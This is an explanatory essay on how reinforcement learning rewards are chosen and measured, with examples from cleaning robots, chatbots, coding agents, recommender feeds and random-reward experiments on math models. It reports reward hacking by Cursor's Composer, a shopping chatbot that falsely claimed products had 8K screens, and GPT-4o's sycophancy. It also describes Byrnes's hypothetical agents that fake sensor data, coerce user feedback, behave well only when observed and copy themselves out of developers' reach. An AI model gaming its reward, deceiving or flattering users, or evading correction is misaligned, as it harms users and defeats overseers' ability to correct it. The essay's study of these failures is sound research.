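# What a reinforcement learning reward is based on, and whether it is measured correctly

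## How a reward signal is made

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called a reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and race simulated cars, and AI companies use it to train the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to show the system the right action, but someone still has to decide what earns a reward and set up a way to measure it.

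### The learning loop

The standard model consists of an agent, which learns, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state *s*, and takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward *r*. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(*a*|*s*), which gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*.

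An agent that chased only the next reward would pass up anything that takes patience. The usual objective is therefore the discounted return, a sum over all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a point that arrives ten steps later than another is worth about 0.35 as much. The value of a policy is its expected return, averaged over randomness in the environment and the policy, and training changes the policy to raise that value. In the simplest methods, the agent tries an action and compares the reward with a running average. The action becomes more likely in future if the reward is above the average and less likely if it is below, and the designer's wishes affect this calculation only through the reward.

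The reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004 by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, holds that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected running total of a single number the agent receives. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) also uses a reward signal, but for a different reason. An agent needs some way to learn its goal, and most agents can't be assumed to understand an explanation in words, so the paper adds a separate communication channel that carries only a signal of how good the current situation is.

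### From outcome to number

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the usual diagram, in which reward comes from the environment, is a simplification. Strictly, they wrote, reward is "an interpretation of the state of the environment", and a more accurate picture would include a separate goal system to do the interpreting. For convenience, they treated that system as part of the environment.

A reward signal is produced and used in a chain of six parts, which together may be called a reward protocol. The first is the *outcome* the designer cares about. The intended reward, r*, is the score the designer would give if they could see and value that outcome directly. The second is the *basis*, the quantity, event or judgement from which the protocol computes the reward. *Measurement* turns the basis into a reading, and a *scoring rule* turns the reading into a number. *Delivery* carries the number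 to the learner, after every step or only at the end, and the *update* changes the policy in response.

Even a board game needs decisions at several of these links. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes the apparently simple reward for DeepMind's Go program, which was zero on every move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The developers had to adopt a rule set that gives a computable score for any game, because the rule sets that people use for Go disagree about some rare final positions. OpenAI's team for the video game Dota 2 relied more on the scoring rule, rewarding a weighted sum of several signals from the game, with weights that expert players had chosen. Training was about ten times slower when they rewarded only wins and losses. Sony's researchers rewarded their racing agent for progress around the track, but behind a fast opponent it learned to follow and collect the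 reward without risking a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking.

### A cleaning robot, paid three ways

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, give an example of why the basis of a reward matters. If a vacuuming agent is judged by the amount of dirt it cleans up, they warn, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. The owner wants a clean floor, but measuring how clean a floor is takes more work than weighing dirt.

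Suppose an office gathers 50 grams of dust overnight and the robot works a ten-hour day. Vacuuming the whole floor takes two hours, while pushing the dust under the sofa, out of the camera's view, takes one. The designer might give the robot a point for every hour the floor is clean, for every hour the camera image shows no dirt, or for every 10 grams of dust in the bin.

| What the robot does all day | Paid for a clean floor | Paid for a clean image | Paid for dust collected |
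|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuums once, then docks | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Pushes the dust under the sofa, then docks | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Vacuums, tips the bin out, vacuums again, five rounds in all | 0 | 0 | 25 |

A different behavior scores highest in each column. A learner trained on the dust column would be right to spend the day emptying its bin onto the carpet, because the reward is its only standard. The flaw in the camera column is harder to notice. Ordinary vacuuming earns 8 of the 9 available points there, so a designer who watched training before the robot had tried the sofa would see nothing wrong.

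Teaching code uses both the dust basis and the clean-floor basis. *The Vacuum World*, a simulator written in Lisp, gives 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed and subtracts one point per step and 1,000 if the agent fails to return home. A homework simulator by Lanigan gives points for each clean square at each time step and subtracts points for moving. The two schemes favour much the same behaviour in a simulated room where the agent has no action for putting dirt down, because the agent cannot exploit the fault in the dust basis.

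The clean-floor reward matches r*, since a clean floor is what the owner wants. The camera and dust rewards both depart from it, though not necessarily for the same reason, and a little notation keeps the possible reasons apart. Let *p* be the reward that a flawless instrument would give on the chosen basis, and *m* the measured reward, the number the learner actually receives. Then

m − r* = (p − r*) + (m − p)

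The term p − r* is the error from choosing the wrong basis or scoring rule. Where the basis only stands in for the outcome, p is a proxy reward. The term m − p is the protocol's error in measuring that basis. Reducing one error does not reduce the other. For example, a better scale under the dust bin would record the 250 grams more exactly, but the robot would still tip them out.

Whether the camera example is a problem with the basis or with the measurement depends on what the designer meant. If the basis is the state of the floor and the camera is the instrument, then dust under the sofa is a measurement error, which a second camera might fix. If the basis is the image itself, the camera measures it perfectly, and the error is in the choice of basis. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, but drawing the distinction is useful because it requires the designer to state what the instrument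 is supposed to measure.

### What the reward hypothesis requires

The clean-floor column suggests that a good reward for the robot at least exists. Does one exist for every goal? Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, answered by working out exactly what a goal must be like. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. Four of their conditions are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

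- Completeness: any two lotteries are comparable, with ties allowed.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of some third thing C dilutes both.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these four conditions have a utility function *u* over whole histories. That is not yet a usable reward. One could always pay the agent the change in utility that each step brings, but computing the payment might take a complete memory of the past. What practitioners want is a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the latest step. For this Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step *t* in front of two futures A and B, and the gap between them must shrink by a factor γ(t) that depends on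 *t* alone:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

Let B be the empty history, with utility zero, and let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. The equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is the discounted return built up one step at a time. By the theorem, a Markov reward and a discount that represent the preferences exist if and only if all five axioms hold.

Some reasonable goals fail the test. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that completeness rules out values that can't be compared, and some philosophers think happiness and justice are such values. Bowling and colleagues use a small decision problem to show that hard limits violate independence. A similar problem arises for the robot if it must keep the floor clean for as long as possible but may break at most 0.1 vases a day on average. Plan A gives six clean hours and 0.1 breakages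 a day, while plan B gives eight hours and 0.2 breakages, so A is better because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides between each plan and a day spent idle. The averages halve, which puts both options within the limit, with three clean hours for A and four for B. B is now better, although independence requires that mixing the same idle day into both plans leave their ranking unchanged.

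*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) describes a third kind of failure. A robot on a grid has to go all the way round an obstacle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. No reward computed from position and move alone can rank those two policies above all the others, because whether a clockwise step is good depends on which way the robot was already going. If steps in both directions are rewarded, a robot that shuttles between two squares gets as much reward as one that completes the circuit. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom, and cite later work that removes it by enlarging the state.

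These limits are real, but they explain little of what goes wrong with the cleaning robot, because a suitable reward exists for its task and the designer wrote down a different one.

### Two senses of "arbitrary"

People sometimes call rewards arbitrary numbers. In one sense they are. A reward of "7" means nothing on its own, as Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, put it; it has meaning only through the preferences it stands for. Multiply every reward by ten and every policy keeps its rank. Add a constant *c* to every reward in a task that never ends, with a fixed γ below 1, and every policy's value rises by the same c/(1 − γ). (A particular algorithm may still learn faster or slower after such a change. The best policy stays the same.)

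When an agent's behaviour affects when a task ends, shifting the zero point of the reward can change which behaviour is best. Suppose an agent in a maze gets −1 point per step until it leaves, with no discounting. Leaving in 20 steps scores −20, and leaving in 50 scores −50. If two points are added to every step, the scores become +20 and +50, so the agent does better by staying in the maze longer. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues is consistent with this. It determines the reward up to a positive scale factor but doesn't allow a constant to be added, because the empty history must stay at zero.

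A designer is free to choose the basis of a reward, but changing the basis sets a different task, while changing only the units does not. In the table, the dust and clean-floor columns rank the robot's three days differently, so no rescaling turns one into the other.

### Whose preferences, and who observes

The theorem takes preferences as given and does not specify whose they are or what that person can see. Abel, Precup and colleagues illustrate this gap with Alice, a designer who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent who receives only the signal she translates it into. Bowling and colleagues treat two cases, one where the agent can compute the reward from its own observations and one where an outside observer supplies it. In the second case, the preferences are over what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes.

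What Alice observes may also leave out some of what matters. If she sees only camera images, the theorem gives a reward that exactly matches her preferences among images. Hiding dust under the sofa then gets the highest reward, even though her preferences satisfy all five axioms.

Mathewson argues that rewards have always come from people, at first researchers and game designers, then experts in the task, and more recently large numbers of non-experts. He adds that the people who write a reward may not be the ones who live with the resulting behaviour. Whose preferences count is a pressing question for language models, because the desired outcome is a good answer and there is no game engine to score it.

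### Two protocols for language models

For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text or, more simply, the whole answer. In learning from human preferences, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks by giving each answer a score. The usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at 1/(1 + e^−(r₁−r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a probability of about 73 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is again arbitrary. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.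 The reward is based on a person's judgement of an answer, which can differ from the answer's real worth. The reward model estimates this judgement from inconsistent data, because people disagree with one another, Mathewson notes, and sometimes with themselves from one day to the next.

In learning from automatic checks, a program called a verifier scores the model's answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes code for which a set of tests exists. The verifier compares the final answer with the stored one, or runs the tests, and typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A common training method samples several attempts at the same problem and subtracts the group's average score from each. If three attempts in eight pass, each pass counts as +0.625 and each failure as −0.375. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt counts as 0 and the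 model learns nothing from the problem. This method is easy to run at scale because no rater has to read the answers, but it works only where someone can write the check. The reward can be wrong in its basis or in its measurement. A lucky guess earns the same 1 as a sound derivation, which is a fault in the basis if the designer wanted sound reasoning. A checker that rejects "1/2" because the stored answer is "0.5" makes a measurement error, even if the basis is sound.

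## What the reward can be based on

Developers can base a reward on a rater's preference, a stored answer, a written list of criteria, the behaviour of a product's users, or real-world quantities such as sales and heart rates. The choice determines what the reward can measure, and the options differ greatly in cost.

### Judgements, answer keys and rubrics

The approval used as a reward usually comes from annotators who follow written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in a Meta paper, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, that annotators may not share the priorities of everyday users. Annotators also judge an answer without seeing what happens when someone uses it. They can tell that a cake recipe is clear, for example, but not whether the cake tastes good. Collecting their judgements takes trained people's time, though a reward model trained on a limited number of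 them can score many new answers.

A test suite covers only the cases somebody thought to test, and neither it nor an answer key measures the quality of the work. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs will pass the same unit tests and some make better engineering trade-offs than others, but they all receive the same reward of 1.

Barber and Denain's survey of the trade in training tasks, which the research group Epoch AI published in early 2026, also gives prices. Most tasks, each consisting of an instruction and a grader, cost between $200 and $2,000. A replica website for the model to practise on costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack can cost around $300,000. One company estimates that training then uses about $2,400 of computing per task. A badly made $200 task may therefore waste far more than its price.

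Cursor, which makes a coding editor, gets tests with less effort by using codebases that already have large test suites. To train its Composer 2.5 model, it has an agent delete a feature from such a codebase, then rewards the model for rebuilding the feature so that the tests pass. Cursor warns that making these tasks on a large scale can cause unexpected reward hacking, in which the model gains reward in ways that do not serve the intended outcome.

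Much useful work has no answer key, so a developer can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and have another language model mark each answer against it. The reward then depends on what the rubric's author wrote down beforehand. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives two points for the right drug, two for the right dose and one for plain language. An answer that meets all three criteria but adds a dangerous suggestion still scores five. Someone who knows the field has to write the criteria, and the marking model has to run on every answer and makes mistakes too.

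### What users do

A reward can also be based on user feedback, which a product with many users generates at almost no cost. People who talk to Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, and they do so for about 0.1 per cent of messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with users coming back. When the share of messages to which a new user gave a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher.

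The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would receive a heart. It then trained three versions of a language model, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same. In a live test, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28 per cent more. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

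The tone also became more bubbly, and optimizing too hard for hearts produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart when they close a conversation on a warm note, so a goodbye predicts a heart whether or not the conversation helped. A reward based on hearts also scores a proper refusal too low, because people seldom react warmly when a chatbot turns them down.

### The case for grounded rewards

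In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue that developers rely too much on approval. An expert usually judges whether an action is good before anyone has seen what it leads to, which Silver and Sutton call "human prejudgement". They think this limits the agent because it can't learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They would use grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of actions in the environment. A health assistant could earn reward from a user's resting heart rate, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials scientist's agent from measurements of tensile strength.

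Their main example of the gain is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. The proving system accepts a valid step even if no mathematician would have thought to try it.

Grounded rewards can still come from people. Silver and Sutton count a user's report that a cake was tasty, or that a headache has eased, as grounded because it describes a consequence. An expert who approves the recipe in advance is prejudging, because the expert has not yet seen how the cake turns out.

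An experiment on shopping advice suggests that the timing matters a great deal. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a shop in which a chatbot could see the features of three products but the customer, played by a larger language model, could not. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

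When the customer rated the chat as soon as it ended, training raised the ratings steadily while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that products had 8K screens when none of them did. When the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving a rating, satisfaction and real value rose together. The chatbot could still charm the customer, but its words no longer affected what the customer then learned about the product. These customers were mostly language models, although Liang and colleagues also report that delaying the rating gave better results in a study with human participants.

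The main drawback of a grounded reward is that consequences take time to arrive. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that trials of a new drug can't be finished overnight. A late signal is also hard to trace to its cause. Han and colleagues found that it is much harder to predict whether a user will return weeks later than whether they will give an answer a heart, because returning depends so little on any one answer.

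### A fitness assistant with three sensors

No single quantity in the environment matches what users want from a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton sketch a two-level scheme. At the lower level, the agent learns from a reward that a neural network computes from signals in the environment. At the upper level, user feedback adjusts which signals the network selects and how it combines them. A little human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning. For the goal "improve my fitness", they suggest a reward computed from heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken.

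They give no formula, but the simplest version is a weighted sum:

r = w₁ × steps + w₂ × sleep − w₃ × resting heart rate

Steps are counted in thousands, sleep in hours and heart rate in tens of beats per minute. The agent looks for advice that raises r, and the user's feedback changes the three weights. The table gives invented daily figures for three outcomes the assistant might bring about, and the reward for each under two sets of weights.

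| What the assistant brings about | Steps recorded | Sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward at weights 1, 1, 1 | Reward at weights 0.5, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evening walk | 10,000 | 7 hours | 68 | 10.2 | 19.2 |
| An evening walk and a long one before dawn | 16,000 | 5 hours | 68 | 14.2 | 16.2 |
| The tracker spends the day on a paint shaker | 40,000 | 7 hours | 70 | 40.0 | 34.0 |

With equal weights, the assistant gets a higher reward for getting the user up before dawn than for suggesting the evening walk alone. After a week, the user complains of exhaustion. The upper level halves the weight on steps and triples the weight on sleep, and the evening walk then gets a higher reward than the dawn start. Silver and Sutton have this kind of correction in mind, and it works in this case.

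The paint shaker comes from *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply by Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives. In his example, the agent takes the tracker from the user and straps it to the shaker. The new weights don't solve this. The shaker scores 30w₁ − 0.2w₃ more than the evening walk, so it scores higher unless the weight on steps drops below 1/150 of the weight on heart rate. At that point, 10,000 real steps add less than a tenth of a point, so walking barely affects the reward.

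### Byrnes's objections

The simplest objection is that an agent rewarded for the steps a tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, which would raise the count without any exercise. The other terms in the reward have the same weakness. An agent could lengthen sleep by drugging the user, or raise a Spanish score by bribing the examiner.

Byrnes then applies this to the upper level, where the agent can also influence the user's feedback and so could force the user to give good reports. Silver had suggested in a podcast that a system that registers people's distress would change course before doing serious damage. Byrnes answers that an agent with such a reward might change the signs of distress without addressing the cause.

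He also doubts that choosing between reward functions helps if they are all bad. He pictures the scheme as a search over weights on perhaps a hundred inputs, and argues that every setting of those weights would make a powerful agent dangerous. He acknowledges that this objection depends on how he reads a brief sketch. Silver and Sutton describe a network that takes in the agent's whole interaction with the user and the environment, and such a network might learn that 40,000 perfectly regular steps did not come from a walk. It would probably have to observe the trick, or receive a complaint about it, first, so the scheme depends heavily on corrections arriving in time.

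Byrnes thinks developers will eventually be unable to fix a bad reward by trial and error. They now train an agent, look at what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change the reward and try again. He accepts that this works and expects it to keep working for some time, but he argues that it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. An agent pursuing a high step count, for example, would plan around a developer who would change the reward. It might behave well under observation and copy itself somewhere developers can't reach. Early warning signs would not help much, because developers would train them away and believe they had solved the problem.

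### How far correction can go

Silver and Sutton answer that people already manage each other this way. We set goals and change them when we notice someone gaming them. A system making too many paperclips could have its reward changed at the first signs of human concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They claim only that trial and error can often correct a bad reward, and say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

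Cursor retrains its Composer coding model on the responses of real users and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two reward hacks that resulted from this training. In one, Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting those examples as failures.

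Later the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team was monitoring how often the model edited code, noticed the problem and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues treat each hack as a bug report. They add that fooling real users is harder than gaming a simulated test, because users are trying to get something done.

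Barber and Denain report that models got better at avoiding reward hacking over the preceding year, though the people they interviewed still named it a top concern. Byrnes largely agrees about present systems. In a comment on his post, he predicted that companies would soon fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, without needing any new ideas.

The disagreement is about agents that do not exist yet. Silver and Sutton's argument holds only if feedback arrives before the harm becomes irreversible, and stays informative while a capable agent is learning to make it more favourable. Byrnes's argument requires an agent that plans over long periods, knows that people may change it, can prevent them, and gets nearly all its behaviour from reinforcement learning. Today's chatbots learn mostly by imitating human text, and he accepts their apparent kindness as some evidence that they are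 safe.

Several of Byrnes's assumptions come from Silver and Sutton's own proposal. They want agents that learn mainly from experience and pursue goals over months or years, and they concede that people will have fewer chances to intervene. The Composer episodes are weak evidence about agents like that.

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that if a learner's reward depends only on visible behaviour, penalising it for lying is the same as penalising it for being caught lying. Each round of debugging removes the hacks that developers notice, but the learner is still rewarded for those they miss. A long record of successful fixes therefore shows that developers can deal with the hacks they find, but not how many remain.

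### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a reward based on user ratings helped make an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour an agreeable answer. The company did not work out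 how much of the effect came from the ratings.

The checks before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations gave good results, but none of them tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so this one measured much the same thing as the new reward and was likely to miss the same problems. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial had liked it. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

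Whether a signal counts as grounded depends on the outcome it is supposed to represent. Silver and Sutton list "likes" as a grounded signal, and a thumbs-up is a real event caused by the answer. Someone who asks whether to quit their job, though, usually rates the answer before acting on it. Their thumbs-up is good evidence that the answer pleased them, but as evidence about the advice it is a prejudgement, like the expert's view of the recipe.

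### Engagement and value

Recommender systems had this problem earlier and on a larger scale. Most predict whether a user will engage with an item, by clicking, replying or lingering on it, and rank items accordingly. Many don't use reinforcement learning, but their designers also have to choose a number to maximise. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out that people reply to posts that make them angry and watch addictive videos out of temptation. The paper treats engagement as evidence of value, which nobody observes directly.

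To work out how strong that evidence is, they need one action whose meaning they are willing to assume. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that a user who presses it doesn't value the tweet. In a simplified example with invented numbers, users press the button on 2 per cent of the tweets they don't value and never on the others. If they press it on 1 per cent of the tweets they have clicked, they don't value half of those tweets. If they press it on 0.2 per cent of the tweets they have retweeted, they don't value only a tenth of them, so a retweet is much better evidence of value than a click.

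The full method also handles combinations of actions. On data from millions of users, it ranked retweets above replies and replies above clicks. But it can't determine what counts as value, which the designers decided when they chose the button. They also had to supply rough estimates of quantities missing from the data.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), a later audit, measured the gap directly on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

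Participants in an audit of Twitter preferred the tweets selected by engagement ranking to a chronological list by only 0.06 standard deviations overall, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological list by 0.18. Engagement ranking also selected angrier tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Twitter's experiments had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered only one point in time.

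Asking people what they want has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell. But most of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, while hostility towards that side stayed about as common. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) listed balance and entertainment among the things they value in a news feed. A designer who rewards stated preferences still has to decide how much each should count.

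A click is a consequence of what the system showed, and the platform's logs can count clicks almost perfectly, so m − p, in the notation of the cleaning robot, is close to zero. A reward for clicks would therefore be fully grounded and accurately measured, but it would represent people's attention, while the designer wanted to give them something they value.

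## Rewards with no source outside the model

A click at least records something a person did, but researchers have also trained language models on rewards that contain no information from outside the model. In the extreme case, each reward is assigned at random. A less extreme method rewards answers that match the model's own most common answer. Both methods have raised scores on mathematics tests, sometimes almost as much as correct rewards did, which raises the question of how much information about the outcome a reward needs to contain.

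### Training on coin tosses

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model that Alibaba built for mathematics, with five different rewards, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of them.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
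| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| An answer matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong labels were the model's own common mistakes, and Shao and colleagues suspect that many were close enough to the truth that training on them rewarded mostly sound reasoning. The effect of random rewards is harder to explain. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Under random rewards, a good attempt is as likely to land below that average as above it, so if most of the rewarded attempts are correct, most of the penalised ones are too.

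Other model families mostly did not show these gains. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models improved little or got worse when a coin toss set the reward. Even for Qwen, correct rewards worked clearly better than the others on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are newer than the models. The other rewards changed Qwen's score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Clipping, memory or strength

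Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. The limit typically takes effect once training has changed the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) by more than 20 per cent of its starting value. Above that range, a good reward no longer pushes the probability up, but a bad one still pushes it down. Below the range, the reverse holds. Clipping therefore tends to pull a token that starts at 50 per cent back towards the range of 40 to 60 per cent. A token that starts at 85 per cent cannot reach its upper limit, which would be 102 per cent, so only the lower limit affects it, pushing its probability up. Random rewards with clipping would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

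Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned in Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9 per cent of those answers right, against 28 per cent of the rest. Training with rewards set by coin toss raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent. Forcing the model to begin each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. With clipping turned off, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance.

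Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the wording exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 3.8 per cent. On the newer LiveMathBench, both scored zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model.

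They also found that part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from overcoming the effect of the official chat formatting, which lowers the untrained model's score. Training largely brings the model back to what it could do without the formatting. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post that accompanies the coin-toss experiment, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list the coin-toss experiment among several whose reported scores differ from official or standardised ones.

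Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers inside the network. As Qwen trained on wrong labels, it assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of problem and answer, as one would expect if it were retrieving answers and getting worse at everything else. Llama, trained the same way, assigned lower probability to both. Yan and colleagues located the retrieval in layers 18 to 20 and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling particular neurons. Qwen also made small gains on LiveMathBench, which they attributed to better formatting and abilities it already had.

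Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping and the memory explanations. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of Qwen's tokens, and the model often improved with clipping off and sometimes declined with it on. They think the strength of the starting model matters most. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoner improved under random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain in the same way even though it had probably met the same test questions, so memory alone is not enough. Memory may still help, because the models behind the improved Llama also showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

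Their theory is weaker than their experiments. If *n* of *G* attempts at a problem are correct, correct scoring gives those attempts a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, and random scoring removes all of it on average. With 16 attempts, the average loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less, but only because correct scoring would have given it less. The formula helps to explain why strong models have steadier runs, but it doesn't explain where an improvement comes from.

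*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, treats the question as open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible, since a model could have a strong habit from memorising the answers, and clipping could strengthen that habit.

### Random rewards as a probe

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses random rewards as a measuring tool. It proves that if each reward is an independent coin toss, changing which answers count as correct would not affect the training. The reward therefore can't teach the model which answers are right, and any gain must come from what the model and the prompt already contain.

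They applied this to two saved versions of OLMo-2, using synthetic arithmetic problems. One version came from the end of pretraining on general text, and the other from slightly later, when the developers had begun training on more selective, task-focused data. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The same number of wrong answers were rewarded by chance for both versions, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. Leaked test questions can't fully explain it either, since the problems were synthetic.

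The prompt also affected the results. In one test, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens. The best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent when they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run scored above 23 per cent without that instruction.

Across OLMo-2's development they describe three stages, with these average gains from ordinary training on correct and random rewards:

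| Version of OLMo-2 | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Start of task-focused training | large | 26.8 points |

Four of the eight runs reached between 59 and 77.5 per cent and account for most of the last random-reward figure. Over twelve versions from the task-focused phase, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 in only three. Someone who wanted to keep only the good runs would need an answer key to identify them, which would bring back the information that the coin toss had left out.

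A gain under random rewards shows that the starting score understated what the model could do with a little disturbance, but not that correct rewards are unnecessary. At the end of pretraining, OLMo-2 needed correct rewards to make nearly all of its progress, and so did Qwen on fresh arithmetic problems. Gains under random rewards do weaken the evidence for other rewards. On MATH-500, scores rose 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, so only the 7.7-point difference is evidence that the correctness of the reward mattered. In a later revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

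### The majority answer as the key

A reward based on the model's own answers contains some information about correctness, because an answer the model reaches repeatedly is often right. *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) uses this to train a model on test questions without their solutions. The model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The model is then trained on 32 of these attempts, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent, although Wu and colleagues found signs that this test had also leaked into the model's training data.

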